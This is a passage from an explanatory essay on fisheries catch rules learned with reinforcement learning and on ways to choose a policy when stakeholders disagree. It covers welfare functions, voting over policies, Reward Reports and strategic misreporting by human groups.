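The largest total catch comes from closing the fishery when the stock is small and taking most of the catchable fish when it is large. Someone who wants steady catches should never close it completely, because they value the first tonne in a bad year so highly.

Comparing only constant rates hides much of the conflict between the three definitions, and how much each side gives up by accepting a constant rate. The best constant rates were 7 per cent for total harvest, 6 per cent for steady catches and 5 per cent for trophy fish, so negotiators who considered only constant rates could agree on 6 per cent and conclude that the dispute had been trivial. But the best constant rate for total harvest yields about a third less than the best ramp, and the best constant rate for trophy fish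 scores less than half as much as the best learned rule.

### When the learned rule wins

The scores below are averages over 500 simulated runs. They are comparable only within a column, because each utility has its own unit.

| Rule | Total harvest | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate | 71.7 | 173.8 | 35.3 |
| Default ramp | 85.6 | 94.6 | 38.2 |
| Best ramp | 105.7 | 189.4 | 39.2 |
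| Network given biomass | 98.3 | 189.8 | 36.1 |
| Network given biomass and mean weight | 95.8 | 135.0 | 78.7 |

(The 2024 paper's own table appears to swap the labels of the two ramps. The order here follows its text, which names the optimised ramp as the best rule for total harvest.)

For total harvest, the best ramp beat the better of the two networks by 7 points. That lead is real, because with 500 runs each average is accurate to about one point. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues treat scores within one standard deviation of the best, here about 22 points, as similar, but that standard deviation measures how much one simulated millennium differs from another. By their standard, even the default ramp is similar to the best one, although a fishing company would catch about a fifth less with it.

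For steady catches, the best ramp and the simpler network nearly tied. The default ramp's very low score is misleading. The researchers set its thresholds from an estimate of the best stock size, which they calculated by dividing the average yearly score by the harvest rate. This is reasonable when the score is a weight of fish, but here the score is a weight raised to the power 0.6. The estimate came out at 2.89, compared with 1.02 for total harvest, so the rule closed the fishery whenever the stock was below 1.16. At that level, the best ramp for steady catches takes about 12 per cent of the stock.

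The network that also received mean weight scored only 135 for steady catches. It could have matched the simpler network without using the extra input, so its training must have failed to find a much better rule. A learned score is therefore only a minimum for what a network could achieve, and a ramp that outscores a network isn't necessarily the best possible rule.

For trophy fish, the network with both numbers scored twice as high as any other rule. It fishes hard when the stock is small and lightly when the stock is large. A large stock with a low mean weight usually means that a boom has filled the lake with young fish, so the network fishes lightly until they grow and then takes many of them in a short pulse. Carl Walters, a co-author of the study, had described such pulse fishing in 1969 for fisheries that cannot avoid killing fish of all ages.

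Here, changing the definition changed the shape of the best rule as well as its settings. A ramp rule cannot reduce fishing as the stock grows, or respond to mean weight, whatever the values of x₁, x₂ and y.

The gain seems to come mainly from including mean weight as an input. Without it, the network did slightly worse on trophy fish than the best ramp. The study didn't test a hand-written rule that used mean weight, so it doesn't show that a neural network is necessary. The gain also depends on young fish dying when anglers catch them. If a manager could require anglers to release small fish and most of those fish survived, a simple size limit might achieve much of the same result.

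*Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, a summary from one author's institute, the Quantitative Fisheries Center, describes the version published in *Fish and Fisheries* in 2025. It reports the same result, that RL could not beat the classic rules for yield or consistent catches but did beat them for more complex objectives.

### Three fisheries, but no negotiation

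Each search maximised one utility, so the study has no Pareto front and no compromise rules. It also reports each rule's score only on the utility that the rule was designed for, so it doesn't show how the trophy rule does on steady catches, which would matter to a fishing guide. The trophy rule probably does very badly on them, since it alternates between pulses and long waits, and it might also disappoint an angler who wins a licence during a wait.

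The researchers chose the utilities themselves, without any bargaining among fishers. The utilities count only fish that are caught, so they leave out anyone who values walleye left in the lake. That person might well prefer the default ramp, which never takes more than 7 per cent, to a rule that sometimes takes 80 per cent. The default ramp is meant to be cautious, so its lower yield is a weak objection to it. The researchers' complaint about US law is fair, though. By their account, the law requires managers to maximise sustainable harvests but also requires default rules that fail to do so.

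A revised version of the paper raises the question of how RL might reconcile performance with justice, and mentions Indigenous practices, such as rotating harvests, that the usual tests leave out. The simulator has only one lake, so it cannot represent rotation among lakes. Its state would have to include several lakes and when people last fished each one.

Other research gives mixed evidence on how much a more responsive rule helps. Collie, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Harvest strategies for climate-resilient fisheries*, found that fixed rules did nearly as well as the best changing ones, except when fish stocks were unproductive. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared rules for three stocks and found that adaptive ones could preserve more fish in poor periods and allow larger catches when conditions improved. Neither result depends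 on RL. Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, in *MOOR*, apply offline RL to fisheries. Their program learns from existing records instead of by trial and error on a real stock, where a mistake could take years to show.

### Explaining a rule to the people who fish

A manager can draw a ramp-shaped catch rule using only three numbers. *Harvest Control Rules* (California Department of Fish and Wildlife) describes a general trade-off between a rule's simplicity and its responsiveness to the state of the stock. McGregor and colleagues chose a decision tree for their Oregon fire policies for similar reasons.

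The walleye network has 2,800 numbers but only two inputs, so a one-page chart can show the harvest rate for every combination of biomass and mean weight. An angler could look up this year's figures and check the harvest rate. The bends in the curve are harder to explain, since they may be partly due to chance in the training. When the goal was steady catches, the study found that rules with quite different shapes performed almost equally well, so a manager with that goal can choose the simplest with almost no loss in performance.

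A network with dozens of inputs is much harder to check. For example, in *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, Carruthers (2021) trained two networks, each with 57 inputs and 2,017 adjustable numbers, to estimate the tonnes of tuna in the eastern and western areas. The catch rule then set each area's catch at a fixed share of its estimate. This was supervised learning, because the networks trained on correct answers, which were the true amounts of fish in simulated seas.

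Carruthers argues that such networks are not "black boxes", because one can change each input slightly and plot how the estimate changes. But the plots are complicated, and in some cases the estimate for the eastern area fell when an index of abundance rose. There may be a good statistical reason for this, since the two stocks mix, but a government would struggle to explain to its fleet why a higher index had led to a smaller quota.

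*Updated CMP Results Following Second Round of CMP Refinements* (Carruthers, 2021) compares rules tuned to leave similar amounts of fish in the sea. The network rule's typical catch was 2,400 tonnes in the west and 40,370 in the east, compared with 2,110 and 36,440 for an early version of the rule that ICCAT, the tuna commission, later adopted. However, the network rule was riskier for the fish in some simulations. Carruthers also warns that a flexible rule trained on simulated futures may do better in similar simulations than in the real ocean.

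That September, a revised network rule was one of only two candidates to pass all six draft screening criteria, according to ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2021 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Species Group* (2021). By 2022 none of the four remaining candidates listed on ICCAT's *abft mse* page was a neural network. The network's developer had reported trouble when the simulations included more random variation, so its absence does not show that governments rejected it because they could not understand it.

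Carruthers first intended the networks to help find improvements to simpler rules, and the walleye researchers propose a similar use for RL, to "inform or aid in harvest control rule design". They compare it to chess, where top players have learned from computer programs to play moves that people once considered nonsensical. On a trophy lake, the lesson would be to check mean weight and wait for the young fish to grow. A manager could turn this into a written rule that closes the lake while mean weight is below a stated figure and allows a stated harvest rate above it. Testing that rule in the same simulator would show how much of the network's advantage it keeps. Anglers could then debate the weight threshold and the harvest rate, both of which they understand.

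## Rules for choosing one policy when stakeholders disagree

Anglers who fully understand a catch rule may still disagree about whether to adopt it. A Pareto front also does not determine which policy to adopt. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed rules for choosing one, but the rules often conflict.

In an invented example, three groups score three policies for a dam from 0 to 10, where higher is better. No policy dominates another.

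| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Farmers | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Anglers | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Worst-off group | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Generalised Gini | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Nash product | 162 | 224 | 150 |

The utilitarian rule picks the policy with the highest total score, A, which is very bad for the anglers. The worst-off rule picks the policy with the highest minimum score, C. Moving from B to C lowers the households' score by 2 points and the farmers' by 3, but raises the lowest score by only 1.

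The generalised Gini function is a compromise between these two rules. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies them by decreasing weights, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

score of B = 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.7

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) points out that equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the worst-off rule. The weights therefore set how much priority worse-off groups get. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the choice moves from B to C. The function always rises when one group gains and nobody loses, so unlike some of the equality measures tried on the Nile, it never favours making everyone equally badly off.

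The Nash product multiplies the groups' scores and selects B, which has the highest product. Doubling any group's score doubles the product, so 2 extra points raise it more for a group that has 2 than for one that has 7.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a more modest rule called Lorenz optimality, which discards a policy if another has at least the same total score and spreads it more evenly. For example, a policy with scores of 9, 8 and 3 would eliminate A. But the rule eliminates none of the three policies in the table, so someone would still have to choose among them.

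### Comparing harms between people

If the anglers had used a scale from 0 to 100 and reported 20, 40 and 60, their numbers would be ten times as large but their opinions would be the same. If they had measured from a worse baseline, as in the no-dam test on Lake Ontario, every policy's score might have been 10 points higher.

| Rule | Original scores | Anglers' scores × 10 | Anglers' scores + 10 |
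|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Worst-off group | C | A | A |
| Generalised Gini | B | C | A |
| Nash product | B | B | A |

Multiplying the anglers' scores changes the choice under three of the four rules. Under the worst-off rule, the choice is now the policy that the anglers like least, because their multiplied scores no longer rank them as the worst-off group. Multiplication doesn't affect the choice under the Nash product, but a change of baseline can.

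Economists and moral philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. The anglers' behaviour cannot show which scale is right, because someone who prefers C to B and B to A makes the same choices whichever scale is used. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) note in *Policy Aggregation* that programs face the same limit. A program that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour cannot distinguish that function from one with every reward doubled. California's regulator avoided the problem by fixing dollar values for each kind of harm, but people can dispute those values too.

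### Voting over all possible policies

Alamdari and colleagues propose using only each group's ranking of the policies. Under the Borda count, a common voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In the dam example, A gets 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2, whatever units the anglers use.

A vote on three policies depends heavily on who picked the three, but ranking every policy one by one is impossible. The paper's own small test problem has 243 states and six actions, so the number of policies without randomness has 190 digits. Alamdari and colleagues replace counting with measuring volume:

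1. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. A dam policy might spend 12 per cent of its time releasing water from a full lake.
2. All the achievable lists of shares form a geometric body with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. The shares must add up to 1, and a policy must enter each state as often as it leaves it.
3. A group's average reward is the sum of each share times the reward for that state and action. The policies that a group likes less than a given one therefore all lie on one side of a flat cut through the body.
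4. The volume on that side, divided by the whole volume, is the policy's rank for that group. A rank of 0.8 means that the group prefers it to 80 per cent of all policies.

Multiplying a group's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves every rank unchanged.

Several voting rules can then be applied to policies. Under the proportional veto core, a group of voters can block a share of the policies equal to its share of the votes. With three groups, each in turn removes slightly less than a third of the total volume of policies, starting with those it likes least, so some policies always remain. Under approval voting, each group approves every policy it ranks above a set level, such as 0.9, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Borda count adds up each policy's ranks across the groups and selects the policy with the highest total.

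The max-quantile rule selects the policy whose lowest rank among the groups is as high as possible. Some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for every group. The proof uses the policy at the body's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so every group prefers this policy to at least 1/e of the others.

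No higher guarantee is possible in general. If three actions each harm a different group, splitting the time evenly gives every group a rank of 44 per cent, and any other split leaves some group lower. With more groups and actions, the figure falls towards 37. (The paper's proof gives each group a favourite action instead. This seems to be a slip, because an even split among three would then rank at 56 per cent.)

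The guarantee is fairly weak, since "all policies" includes many that no operator would consider, such as emptying the lake at random. But it is only a minimum, and every stakeholder may rank the best policy for a real problem much higher.

### What the voting rules cost

Max-quantile policies are relatively easy to find. The program tries a rank, checks whether any policy reaches it for every group, and then raises or lowers the rank. Finding the winner under approval voting is much harder. When the required rank is above 7/8, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. Standard optimisation software still solved the researchers' test problems.

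In those tests, an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at each step. A neglected warehouse becomes risky and may then have an incident. The groups care about different warehouses and assign different penalties to incidents. The table gives averages over ten versions of the problem, with each group's results rescaled from 0 for its worst policy to 1 for its best. The Nash score here is the geometric mean of the groups' rescaled results, which is the n-th root of their product for n groups.

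| Rule | Gini coefficient, 5 groups | Nash score, 5 groups | Gini coefficient, 10 groups | Nash score, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off group | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The max-quantile rule gave the most equal results, while summing the raw scores almost ignored one group. However, the researchers had multiplied each group's penalties by a random number, so rules that use raw scores were almost certain to do badly. Summing the rescaled scores would also have avoided this problem, but the experiment didn't include that rule.

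Each voting rule took less than ten minutes to run. Measuring the ranks from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems with more than thousands of states, actions or groups will need better algorithms. The Deschutes forest, with its million pixels, is therefore too large for the current ones unless someone simplifies it drastically.

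Ranks also treat all groups as if they had the same amount at stake, a problem that faster computers would not fix. A family that could lose its house gets no more influence than an angler who could lose a few weekends of fishing, although most people would say the family's loss is worse.

The volumes also depend on how the modeller describes the problem. Suppose a dam can only hold or release water, and one group always wants to hold it while another always wants to release it. The max-quantile policy holds water half the time. If the modeller lists releases through two identical gates as separate actions, the same rule holds water only 29 per cent of the time, which shifts harm onto the group that wants to hold it. This happens because more of the listed policies now release water most of the time, so holding water even 29 per cent of the time ranks well for that group.

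### Policies that remember past losses

Siddique and colleagues use the generalised Gini function in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). Their programs learn policies for many sets of weights, from mild to strong priority for the worse-off. The largest weight always goes to whichever objective is doing worst at the time, so a user cannot permanently favour any one objective.

A policy that accounts for past losses can be fairer than one based only on the present. In the paper's example, the first of two users has received 10 points so far and the second has received none. The program can now give the second user 10 points or give each user 5. The Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other.

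| | 10 to the second user | 5 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Score counting only future points | 2 | 5 |
| Final totals | 10 and 10 | 15 and 5 |
| Score of the final totals | 10 | 7 |

A program without memory splits the points evenly and leaves the first user far ahead. If the state includes each user's total so far, the program makes up for the earlier imbalance. California's power companies would need a similar record to share shutoffs among towns. The paper proves only that a policy with memory can do at least as well as one without. This is unsurprising, since a policy need not use its memory, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

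One experiment simulates conserving sea otters and northern abalone, both endangered. The otters eat the abalone, so helping one species can harm the other. The program can introduce otters, control their numbers, stop poaching, combine the last two at half strength, or do nothing. The other tests involve collecting three kinds of resource on a grid and choosing web advertisements for seven products.

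Three versions of the method (Gini weights alone, with memory, and with both memory and random choices) had higher Gini scores than the standard multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) programs in every test, partly because the standard programs were not trained to maximise that score. In the otter test, adding memory improved the score, and adding random choices improved it further.

Fairness didn't seem to reduce the range of good policies. The version with memory and randomness had the largest hypervolume in all three tests, although in the advertising test the differences were much smaller than the margin of error. Each result is an average of only five training runs.

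Randomizing the policy has the same weakness as tossing a coin each winter to set a lake's level. The method scores expected totals, so a lottery that gives everything to one group can count as perfectly fair before the draw. Siddique and colleagues also argue that policies found with ordinary weighted sums always include the fairest one. This is true only if such lotteries are acceptable. Otherwise, weighted sums can miss the fairest compromise, as they did on the invented lake.

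### The case against a formula

All these rules require each group to already have a definite score or ranking for every policy. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that groups often don't. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a right answer exists and a program could learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard that a program could learn.

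The word "safe" has been compared to "heap". If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, on many views no fact determines which grain's removal ends the heap. People can draw a line, but they decide where it goes rather than discover it. With the new definition of a flooded building on Lake Ontario, owners discovered the harm, but the committee still had to decide that it counted as flooding.

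Dobbe and colleagues also use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose someone cannot choose between saving a marsh and protecting ten houses. If the two were exactly equal, adding one acre to the marsh would settle the matter, but the person would probably still be torn. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it always ranks two options as equal or one as better. A developer who writes the sum therefore makes a political choice, perhaps without noticing.

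Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give people ways to object at every stage, from defining the problem and choosing what to model to setting the objective and deploying the system. People should have both a real chance to change the system ("voice") and a way to leave it ("exit"). If disagreement persists, not building the system should remain an option.

In most of the cases here, the option to leave gives people little protection, because few families can easily leave a lakeshore or the only power grid in their area. Choosing not to build the system is also a decision about who is harmed. A dam has to release some amount of water every day, even if that amount is zero, so if no new policy is adopted, the old one stays in force and the same people continue to be harmed under it.

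Explicit weights also have a good case in their favor, because people can see and object to them. California's staff could work out the price that power companies were putting on a life only because the companies had written down their weights and ranges. A committee that decides by discussion also trades some harms against others, but nobody can check the rate it uses.

Stakeholders can object to a policy more precisely when its objectives are scored separately. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot uses a single combined score, its owner can learn only that swerving would have been 3.451 points worse. With separate scores, the owner can learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then dispute the estimate or say that the extra risk was worth taking.

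An agency can combine the two approaches by publishing the results of several rules before anyone decides. In the dam example, B does not come last under any of the four rules on any of the three scales, because every group ranks it second. That makes B a reasonable starting point for discussion among the groups, though it doesn't prove B is right.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for recording such choices. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the idea as a way for the people affected to discuss a system's goals before it goes into use.

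A Reward Report has six sections, which cover the basic details, the purpose, the people and institutions affected, the technical design, the tests and the plans for maintenance. Some of its questions would have been useful in the earlier cases. Designers have to explain how they scaled the terms of the reward, so the Deschutes researchers would have had to explain how they scaled dollars, smoky days and vegetation in their composite. Designers also have to list the "oversight metrics" that they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why they left them out.

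The designers update the report after the system goes into use. They name events that require a review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. They record what they changed and why in a changelog. Updating the report this way suits problems where the definition of harm changes, as it did when Piazza Cavour sank and lowered the flood threshold for Lake Como.

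The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and an appendix covers traffic control. These examples show that the questions can be answered, but they don't test whether a report changes a decision or settles a dispute. The designers write the report themselves, and the format gives nobody else a veto. An agency could fill in every section and still ignore the objections it recorded, unless a regulator or a court could make it respond.

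### Exaggerated preferences

Groups that know how a rule works have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the anglers score A, B and C at 0, 0 and 10 instead of 2, 4 and 6, the totals become 18, 15 and 20, so their favourite, C, wins. Capping scores at 10 does not prevent this.

Rankings leave less room for exaggeration, but groups can still manipulate them. If the anglers falsely rank B first in the Borda count over the three policies, B gets 4 points and ties with A, the policy they like least. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance either sometimes rewards a false ranking or lets one voter dictate the result. Alamdari and colleagues expect a similar result for their method. They suggest inferring preferences from behaviour, because a group would then have to act against its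 own interests to mislead the program. This seems hard to apply to a dam, since a farmer's daily behaviour gives little evidence of which release rule the farmer prefers.

Payments can remove the incentive to lie. Rădulescu and colleagues describe this approach, called mechanism design. In one standard version, each group pays for the loss that its report causes the others. If each point in the table is worth $1 million, anglers who exaggerate move the decision from A to C and gain $4 million, while the households and farmers lose a total of $8 million. The anglers would owe that $8 million, so they do better by reporting honestly.

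Rădulescu and colleagues note that the method typically requires optimal or near-optimal policies and people who can state their preferences exactly. The searches used for dams and forests cannot guarantee such policies, and few people could state their preferences that precisely. Using money as the common unit also gives more influence to those who can afford to pay.

### Groups with no seat

If nobody scores the policies for the anglers, A is best for both remaining groups and wins under all four rules. The Pareto front then contains only A, and the dispute seems to have disappeared. Dobbe and colleagues warn about animals and about people whom the designers never thought of as users. Future generations can be left out in the same way.

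Someone can speak for an absent group, as the Deschutes researchers did for their four constituencies, but that person's guesses then count as the group's preferences. A human always has to guess on behalf of the marsh birds of Lake Ontario, though a biologist who counts nests can do this well.

The Borda count also depends on how many seats each group has. If the anglers register as three clubs with the same preferences, A gets 4 points, B 5 and C 6, so C wins. The worst-off rule gives the same result however many clubs there are, which helps when nobody can agree on what counts as one group, but it also protects a three-member club as much as a town of 30,000.

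Designers who write a Reward Report are supposed to name the affected parties whose interests they do not intend to consider. An honest list would help an excluded group object, provided that the group hears about the report and someone is required to consider the objection.
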